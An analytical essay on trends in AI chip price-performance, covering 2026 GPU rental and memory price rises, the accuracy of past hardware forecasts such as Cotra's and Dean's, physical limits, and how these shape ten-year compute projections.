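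The H100 of 2022 had about 13 times the P100's performance per dollar. Performance per dollar grew 53 percent a year from the P100 to the H100 and 42 percent a year from the H100 to the GB300. If the H100 is dated half a year later, when its sales began to grow quickly, the first rate falls to 48 percent and the second rises to 53 percent. The long comparison has only three points, but it gives no sign of a lasting change in the growth rate in 2024.

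The next cycle has begun with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to Eastmoney's report on the company's earnings call, *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). That is about 19 percent of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, close to Blackwell's share of chip spending at the end of 2024. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, writes that the largest cloud companies put the new chips into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. If average price-performance rises steeply again in 2027, the most likely cause will be another switch between generations.

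### What peak performance per dollar leaves out

Multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation is meant to keep a switch to shorter numbers from counting as progress. A chip that can do 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second gets the same score for both. This is a sensible way to compare chips from different years, but it understates the gain for a customer whose AI model runs just as well on shorter numbers.

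The correction, multiplying speed by the number of bits, fails when a chip is unusually fast at one precision. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's B300, the GPU in the GB300, does 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second but 14,000 trillion 4-bit ones, so its 4-bit score is still 56 percent higher after the correction. Epoch AI seems to have used the 4-bit speed. The P100 does about 20 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 320 trillion. Two hundred times that is 64,000 trillion, much closer to the B300's 4-bit score of 56,000 trillion than to its 8-bit score of 36,000 trillion.

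Measured at 8-bit instead of 4-bit speed, the GB300 delivers about 24 times the P100's performance per dollar rather than 37 times, which amounts to growth of 42 percent a year. The annual growth rate since 2023 falls from 49 to about 40 percent. These lower rates apply to customers who cannot use 4-bit numbers.

Programs also run below a GPU's peak speed. AI Impacts assumed in 2017 that they reach a roughly constant share of the peak, in which case the trend in performance per dollar would be correct even though the level is too high. That assumption has become harder to defend because arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth, the number of bytes memory delivers per second, and a GPU can calculate only as fast as its memory delivers numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit operations per unit of bandwidth grew 32.5 percent a year.

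Price-performance has improved more slowly for tasks limited by memory bandwidth. Bandwidth per dollar grew only 7.8 percent a year between 2007 and 2025, a doubling time of more than nine years. Bandwidth often limits text generation with a large language model because the chip has to reread the model's stored numbers for each new piece of text, although each reading can serve many users.

The measure also excludes the memory and chip-to-chip connections that buyers of AI chips pay for. A $270 AMD gaming card, for example, performs about 2.5 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, nearly twice the average for AI chips at the end of 2025. AI companies still buy the more expensive chips because large models need their much larger and faster memory and better connections.

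Comparisons between manufacturers are even less reliable. On Epoch AI's scale, Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9, Amazon's Trainium2 scores 4.4, and Nvidia's GB300 scores 2.3. But Google and Amazon design these chips for their own use, so Epoch AI prices them at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. Nvidia's prices include its own profit, and its gross margin of 74.8 percent means that its production costs are about a quarter of its revenue. Priced at cost, a GB300 would score about 9, but this estimate is rough because the margin covers all of Nvidia's products.

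This accounting has little effect on the average. The TPU v6e and Trainium2 made up 5 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2025, and leaving them out would lower the average from 2.32 to about 2.2. The accounting would matter more if custom chips took a much larger share of the market, because average price-performance would then rise even if no chip improved.

Servers, networks, buildings and electricity are missing too. Leaving out electricity, at least, probably does not exaggerate progress, because 16-bit performance per watt grew 55 percent a year, faster than performance per dollar. Each chip still needs far more power than before. The power rating of Nvidia's top GPU rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

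### Rising rents in 2026

Epoch AI's sales data stop at the end of 2025. Since then, the cost of renting an existing AI chip has risen.

Rents for the H100 had been falling for two years. IntuitionLabs cites short-term prices from the research firm SemiAnalysis of $6.62 an hour in late 2023 and $2.83 in February 2026. They fell about 38 percent a year in logarithmic terms, almost the same as the 40 percent growth in the price-performance of new chips. The two rates should be similar when supply is plentiful, because rents on old chips have to fall as new chips offer more for the money.

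Prices for longer contracts started rising first. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. If rents had kept falling at the earlier rate, the March price would have been about $1.45. Short-term prices gave little warning, and SemiAnalysis puts them at $2.90 in August 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. By February, however, some types of contract had sold out. A price index misses this kind of scarcity because it still includes the listed price of a chip that nobody can get.

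Later reports agree on the direction but not on the level:

- In October 2026, the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17 to 21 percent, as Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reported.
- In the same month, the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions but $3.53 in a sample of advertised rates, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).
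- In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that some customers were renewing leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price. She also said that B300 rents had risen more than 60 percent since its launch.

Kress has an interest in showing strong demand, and "up to twice" describes the most extreme case. But the data on the rise in the H100's one-year rental price comes from an independent source.

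Averages across many GPUs are less useful. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median advertised rent for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. This group includes Nvidia's B200 and B300, which were hardly available to rent at the start, so much of the increase must come from better chips joining the sample. Despite the shortage, the median for the middle group, which includes the H100, rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

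Renters may not be getting cheaper computation from newer chips either. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November, three to four times the October prices of the H100. The B300 is only about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, though it has 3.4 times the memory. The comparison is rough because the prices come from different indexes, but it suggests that renters are paying for memory, 4-bit arithmetic or access to a scarce chip.

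Companies that buy from Nvidia, by contrast, all pay the same price, according to Kress, who said that Nvidia decides whom to supply first partly by whether a data centre is ready and funded. Nvidia's gross margin was 73.4 percent a year earlier, so its prices rose only about 6 percent relative to its costs, far less than B300 rents did. Companies that manage to buy chips can therefore rent them out at the higher market price, and chip owners get most of the benefit of scarcity.

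Scarcity has reversed the fall in the cost of computation for many renters. A company that rented H100s on one-year contracts got 28 percent less computation per dollar in March 2026 than in October 2025. It is unclear whether costs have also risen for buyers, because no comparable purchase data exist yet for 2026.

The technology itself has kept improving. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs from its partner Broadcom grew about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled, so the average chip shipped was about 20 percent more powerful. Prices for using AI models also fell, by nearly 60 percent between May and November according to Kress. Rents rose over the same period, so the fall must have had a cause other than cheaper hardware, such as more efficient models and software or lower profit margins. Kress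 argued that the lower prices increased demand for computing enough to help push rents up.

### Memory prices

Buyers may soon pay more as well, partly because of memory prices. SemiAnalysis reports that prices rose sharply in early 2026 for both main types of memory chip: DRAM, which holds the data a processor is working on, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. AI chips use stacks of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and advance AI orders now take up about half of the world's available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

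The fall in memory prices had slowed long before this shortage. In the Korean and Japanese indexes that Flamm collected, memory prices fell from 2005 to 2011 at rates that would cut them tenfold in five to seven years. The largest annual fall in the next five years was 14 percent, and even at that rate a tenfold fall would take 15 years.

This slowdown might be part of the industry's usual cycle of gluts and shortages. In Aizcorbe and colleagues' data, memory prices also fell slowly from 2001 to 2004, then faster after 2005. But the slow period after 2011 was longer, which makes a lasting change more likely.

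GPU data fit the same pattern. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' sample, memory per dollar of GPU price grew 9 percent a year between 2007 and 2025, while 16-bit operations per dollar grew 41 percent. This is weaker evidence about memory prices themselves, because a GPU's price also covers its processor and Nvidia's profit, and because high-bandwidth memory costs more than ordinary memory.

Memory is adding more to the cost of AI chips because its price is falling more slowly than it used to. The amount of memory in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs grew 23 percent a year. If the price of each gigabyte falls 14 percent a year, the cost of a GPU's memory still rises 6 percent a year. If prices had kept falling as fast as they did from 2005 to 2011, that cost would have fallen by 10 to 23 percent a year.

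A sudden rise in the price of a component can also cancel months of progress. Suppose that memory makes up a third of the cost of producing an AI chip, that its price doubles, and that Nvidia keeps its percentage margin. The price of the chip then rises by a third. At the 49 percent annual growth rate, price-performance would take about nine months to recover. This would be a downward jump, after which price-performance could keep growing at its old rate from the lower level.

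Nvidia's purchase commitments to suppliers grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter of 2026, mainly because of multi-year memory orders. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs led the company to revise its pricing for its 2028 financial year, which begins in early 2027. If the memory contracts fix today's high prices, they could keep AI chips expensive even after the shortage ends.

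## AI hardware forecasts and changes of rate

A memory shortage that delays AI chips by nine months would barely affect a ten-year forecast. Past computing forecasts have been off by much more than nine months when the trend they extrapolated changed. The size of those errors helps in judging how far to trust current forecasts.

### How extrapolation has fared

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested extrapolation on 53 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, hard disks, solar panels and dozens of industrial chemicals. At each year in each record, they forecast later costs from only the six most recent years of data, then compared the forecasts with actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

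Their model is a random walk with drift:

ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and the shocks have a standard deviation K. With an ordinary fitted trend, a surprise in one year says nothing about later years, because cost should return to the line. In a random walk the surprise is permanent, so each forecast starts from the latest cost and the errors accumulate. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error is

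(error / K)² = (m − 1) / (m − 3) × (τ + τ² / m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate μ. The term τ comes from accumulated shocks. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, and it dominates once the forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back. With m = 5, the typical error is about nine times as large 20 years ahead as it is one year ahead.

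The actual squared errors were about twice what this formula predicts. Good years tend to follow good years. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the predicted errors matched the actual ones at almost every forecast horizon. Progress tended to be slower than forecast more than 11 years ahead, although few records were long enough to test this.

The model has no breaks in trend, but several of the records do, so the measured errors include their effect. Forecasts also improved as the record behind them grew from 4 to 16 years, which would be surprising if growth rates changed often, because older data would then make forecasts worse. The test may somewhat overstate how well extrapolation works. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, and a forecaster halfway through could not have known which ones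 those would be.

Their results give an error band for a ten-year forecast. Transistor costs had a K of 0.24, and with 38 years of transistor data, the 95 percent band runs from about a tenth of the forecast to ten times it. The record for AI chips covers only the nine years from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300, which, with the same K, widens the band to a factor of about 18 in each direction. A forecast that price-performance will grow 54-fold in ten years would then have a band from 3-fold to 950-fold.

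Knowing how many chips the industry will make would not narrow this band much. An experience curve forecasts cost from cumulative production rather than time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that these forecasts were only slightly better than forecasts from trends over time, and that the two methods usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

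Clock speeds are a harder test, because by 2010 they had reached only a tenth of the level implied by the trend before 2003. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile, with volatility K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. By that rule, clock speeds in 2010 were about two standard deviations below the trend. The comparison is rough, because the rule comes from costs and not speeds, but it suggests that a 95 percent forecast band that accounted for this volatility in 2003 would have nearly included even this abrupt a stop.

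Kurzweil's formula predicted that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023. His later chart, which ends in 2023, shows 1.35 × 10¹⁴, about 80 times less. Inflation accounts for less than a factor of two of the gap. The formula predicted that lower level for 2017, so the same error can also be described as a forecast that was six years early.

### What AI hardware forecasts assume

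In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train an AI system with transformative effects, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations in 2025, that the cost of computing would then halve every 2.5 years, and that a dollar would never buy more than 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, computing would reach this limit in about 2078. Cotra expected further gains from smaller transistors, specialized chips and perhaps new technologies such as optical computing, but considered the price forecast reasonably solid only until about 2040.

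In 2022 Cotra raised her forecast for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI's sales data for late 2025 suggest that the actual figure was between about 1.4 and 3.5 × 10¹⁸ in 2020 dollars, if chips run for three years at a third of their peak speed. The lower estimate assumes that servers, networks and power double the cost, and leaves out the extra speed of the newest chips at 4-bit arithmetic. On these estimates, the original forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5 to 9, and the revised one was too high by a factor of 1.1 to 2.7.

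Cotra's forecast of the yearly rate held up better than the starting level. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, judges that Cotra came fairly close on how fast computing would get cheaper. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for a given result. Cotra put it at 30 percent a year, but it turned out to be about 200 percent. The essay also cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, who argued that using single fixed values for such rates made the whole forecast overconfident.

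In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier contests) were more pessimistic. The organizers asked them to forecast the lowest price of a billion operations per second in 2024, 2030 and 2050, and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* converts their answers into Cotra's units. The median forecasts imply that the cost halves every 4.1 years, with a range of 2.6 to 7.5 years. Forecasters cited physical limits, the growing difficulty of progress and scarce materials. Their median forecast for 2024 was equivalent to 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, which was too low. Under the same assumptions, chips sold in late 2024 provided about 1 to 2 × 10¹⁸.

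Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) forecasts a much earlier ceiling. It models a GPU's speed from its transistor size and number of cores, fitted to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and assumes that both features follow their past trends until they reach a limit. In the model, transistors stop shrinking at roughly 0.7 to 3 nm, most likely in about 2030. Designers then keep adding cores until about 2033 by using fewer transistors for each, after which speed stays flat. The forecast range for the start of this plateau is 2027 to 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second.

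This limit applies only to 32-bit arithmetic, and AI companies mostly use other kinds. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, two-thirds of the lower end of the range. Its Tensor Cores, which the model excludes, perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which matches the upper end. The model also excludes chips with several layers of circuits. It treats the names of manufacturing processes as if they indicated transistor size. It also assumes that shrinking continues at its old pace until it stops, but density gains have already become much smaller. A gradual slowdown that starts earlier looks more likely than the model's sharp one.

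Epoch AI also converts the ceiling into price-performance, giving 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar. This appears to be a mistake, because a chip running at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second for three years performs that many operations in total, not per dollar. For a $10,000 chip, the result would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per dollar, about the level of current AI chips.

Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) supplied the hardware numbers for AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Dean expected performance per unit of chip area to grow 35 percent a year, in line with the past. Chip production would grow 65 percent a year until 2027, limited by high-bandwidth memory and by the packaging that joins it to the processor. After that, a shortage of wafers would slow growth to about 25 percent a year. The full cost of owning one H100's worth of computing would fall from $50,000 in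 2023 to $15,000 in 2027, also a gain of 35 percent a year in price-performance.

Dean's forecast has been too low so far. It put production at the equivalent of 5 million H100s in 2024 and 11 million in 2025. Epoch AI's figures for spending and performance per dollar give the same 5 million for 2024 but about 14 to 16 million for 2025, depending on whether the GB300 is rated by its 8-bit or 4-bit speed. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which extends to 2031, relies heavily on Dean's numbers, so any agreement between the two forecasts is not independent support.

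The most recent estimate of the long-run rate is again below 49 percent. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) states that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s, and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips continue the pattern. But its main example, a 17-fold gain from the P100 to the H100 in six years, is equivalent to a doubling every 1.5 years. The example probably includes gains from Tensor Cores and shorter number formats that the longer trend leaves out. According to the overview, those gains are nearly used up because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

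### What different rates add up to in ten years

The table applies these assumptions, and the extremes of Nordhaus's post-war record, to a ten-year forecast.

| Assumption | Logarithmic rate | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median, doubling every 4.1 years | 17% | 5-fold |
| Nordhaus's slowest post-war decade | 21.6% | 9-fold |
| Cotra, doubling every 2.5 years | 28% | 16-fold |
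| Epoch AI's 470 GPUs, doubling every 2.46 years | 28% | 17-fold |
| Five years at 49 percent ordinary growth, then GPUs' rate for 2015–22 | 40%, then 19% | 19-fold |
| Dean, 35 percent ordinary growth | 30% | 20-fold |
| AI chips since 2023, 49 percent ordinary growth | 40% | 54-fold |
| Nordhaus's fastest decade | 74.3% | 1,700-fold |

The 49 percent rate has a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent a year. The uncertainty in this rate alone gives a range from a 22-fold to a 160-fold increase over ten years.

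A fast trend that slows halfway through ends up almost exactly where a steady doubling every 2.46 years does, but after five years the first has gained sevenfold and the second only fourfold. A forecaster in 2030 would therefore probably still not know which path AI chips were on if the next change of rate were a few years away.

If price-performance grows at rate r₁ until year b and at r₂ afterwards, the ten-year gain is

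e^(r₁ × b + r₂ × (10 − b))

Each year the bend is delayed multiplies the result by e^(r₁ − r₂), which is 1.23 for a slowdown from 40 to 19 percent. The next table starts from the present rate of 40 percent and varies the date of the bend and the rate after it.

| Bend after | Progress stops | Slows to 19% | Speeds up to 74.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2-fold | 10-fold | 850-fold |
| 5 years | 7-fold | 19-fold | 300-fold |
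| 8 years | 24-fold | 36-fold | 110-fold |

Moving a moderate slowdown from year 8 to year 2 changes the result by a factor of 3.5. Keeping the change at year 5 but varying the rate that follows changes the result by a factor of about 40. The new rate therefore usually matters more than the date for forecasts of this length. The date matters a lot only when the rate changes drastically, as it would if progress stopped.

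### Price-performance as a share of AI compute growth

AI companies have more computation both because it has become cheaper and because they spend more on it. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.5 by the 1.49-fold annual growth in price-performance gives 5.2, close to the estimated fivefold growth. In logarithmic terms, price-performance contributes about a quarter of the growth and higher spending contributes the rest.

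Price-performance accounts for a larger share of the growth in AI computing as a whole. The total capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and price-performance accounts for 44 percent of that growth. The rest implies that spending on chips grows about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's own quarterly spending figures total about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, a rise of 63 percent, which supports this estimate.

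The table shows what a hardware slowdown would do if spending kept growing as before.

| Growth in chip price-performance | Training compute per year | New AI capacity per year |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 5.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Doubling every 2.46 years | 4.6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 19% logarithmic | 4.2-fold | 2.0-fold |
| None | 3.5-fold | 1.7-fold |

Training compute would keep growing quickly even if price-performance stopped improving entirely. After five years it would be a seventh of what the trend implies, or a little over a year behind. The same sevenfold shortfall would put new AI capacity more than two years behind its own trend.

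The difference arises because spending on the largest training runs has grown faster than total spending on AI chips. This can't continue indefinitely, since one training run can't use more chips than exist. As growth in training budgets slows towards growth in total chip spending, the share of compute growth that depends on price-performance should rise from a quarter towards a half.

Growth in spending also has to slow at some point. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer grew 1.9-fold a year and its power needs doubled each year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had about $7 billion of hardware. At that growth rate, the leading system's hardware would cost about $200 billion by mid-2030. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing adds a year to the time needed to build it,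 which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

So far, changes in spending have altered the growth of AI compute much more than changes in price-performance have. Epoch AI found that new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, when price-performance was nearly flat and demand for the H100 surged after the release of ChatGPT. Growth then dropped to 2.5-fold a year, even though price-performance began to rise steeply in mid-2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

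All these figures count arithmetic, which is a poor measure for some uses. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The agent measure also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. One year that included the switch to Blackwell is weak evidence of the long-run rate, but it shows that price-performance for a particular use can improve much faster than arithmetic per dollar.

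### Are changes of rate common, and in both directions?

Cost records since 1946 show two well-supported changes in the rate of price-performance improvement: the acceleration of the mid-1980s and the slowdown of ordinary processors after 2005. A possible slowdown in the 1970s would be a third. If such changes occur at random, once every 27 to 40 years on average, the chance of at least one in a given decade is between 22 and 31 percent. That is high enough to matter for a ten-year forecast, but a constant rate is still more likely.

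The size and direction of the errors matter more than their number. If a forecaster had extended the rate of each of Nordhaus's post-war periods into the next one, progress would have fallen short of the forecast four times out of five, by factors of 1.3 to about 4. In the remaining case, 1985–95, progress would have exceeded the forecast almost 200-fold. Part of that gap is an artefact of the fitting method and the changing mix of machines, but the acceleration among comparable PCs would still produce a miss of about 27-fold. In Coyle and Hampton's data, extending the 2000–05 rate over the following decade would have overestimated the gain for ordinary processors about 11-fold.

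This supports wide bands on both sides, but not symmetrical ones, because small disappointments were frequent and large surprises were rare. Farmer and Lafond found that progress at long horizons tended to be slower than forecast, which fits the same pattern.

### Do physical limits make the next change a slowdown?

In 1975, Moore correctly predicted a slowdown by splitting past growth into its sources and identifying which was nearly exhausted. The same method gives several reasons to expect slower progress in AI chips.

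Ten-year forecasts depend on whether they count the speed gained from shorter number formats. Excluding the newest chips' extra speed at 4-bit precision, growth since 2023 was about 40 percent a year. At that rate, the gain over ten years would be 29-fold instead of 54-fold.

The other factor is transistor density. Blackwell chips use a version of TSMC's 5 nm process, and Dean expected the Rubin generation to move to 3 nm and gain 1.7-fold in density. The next step, to 2 nm, raises logic density only 1.2-fold and may raise the cost per transistor. Most of the slowdown in density has therefore not reached AI chips yet, but it should start to affect them in the generations after Rubin.

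The absolute limits to transistor size are much less useful for forecasting the next ten years. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* describes a thermodynamic limit that arises because smaller transistors take less energy to switch. But estimates of how much transistor density could still improve vary widely. Epoch AI's 2022 study cites an analysis that gives a range of 20-fold to 100-fold, depending on whether manufacturers can stack circuits in layers cheaply.

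Forecasts based on the exhaustion of one source of growth also warrant caution, because other sources may keep improving. Component counts grew more slowly after 1975, as Moore had predicted, yet the price-performance of computers accelerated in the mid-1980s as processor designs improved and prices fell. Single processors improved more slowly after 2003, but GPUs continued to improve. A limit on transistors is therefore a reason to expect less growth from that source, but it isn't enough to predict the overall rate.

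Price cuts are one source of price-performance gains that physics does not limit. If competition cut Nvidia's gross margin from 75 to 50 percent, its chips would sell for half as much, a gain equal to 1.7 years of progress at the present rate. That could easily hide a slowdown in the technology for a few years, much as falling markups contributed to the chip price declines of the 1990s.

There is a fairly strong case that the next change in AI chips' rate of improvement will be a slowdown, because two identifiable sources of growth are weakening at about the same time. This supports a central forecast below 54-fold, perhaps between 15-fold and 30-fold. But it is a weak reason to rule out higher growth, since nobody before 1985 seems to have identified the sources of the acceleration that followed.

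### AI-assisted chip design

AI itself could speed up gains in price-performance. If AI systems can do a growing share of chip designers' work, companies could try more designs, and the fixed cost of a new chip would fall. That cost now discourages all but the largest buyers from using the newest manufacturing processes. Cheaper design would therefore favour chips specialized for one task and put pressure on Nvidia's margin.

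Even Dean, who expected AI to automate much of AI research by 2027, predicted only a small effect on hardware. Dean cites as early signs OpenAI's plans for its own chip and its hiring of engineers who had designed Google's TPUs, but these are evidence of ambition rather than faster progress. Dean expected AI companies to use automated design mainly for chips that run models rather than train them. The average chip of 2027 would perform 2.4 times as well as an H100 for its area, compared with 2.2 times on the old trend, a difference of 9 percent, or less than four months of progress. Dean expected a small effect because efficiency gains keep getting harder and companies would use most of their automated researchers for other things.

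A forecast for 2027 doesn't show what might happen by 2036, and Dean's estimate is a judgement that isn't based on a model. Past improvements in processor design give a rough idea of how much AI might add. Between 1986 and 2003, better designs made processors 7.5 times faster than chip technology alone would have, a gain of 12 percentage points a year. If AI added as much to the present rate for a decade, the ten-year gain would rise from 54-fold to about 180-fold. That would be a large acceleration, but well short of Nordhaus's fastest decade.

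Manufacturing would limit how soon buyers benefited. To speed up the supply of better transistors, AI would have to shorten the five to seven years TSMC needs for a new process, which involves building and testing physical equipment. New chip designs on existing processes could arrive sooner, but they would still compete for the same packaging capacity and memory. While those are scarce, a better chip may raise its owner's profits more than it lowers the price of computation.
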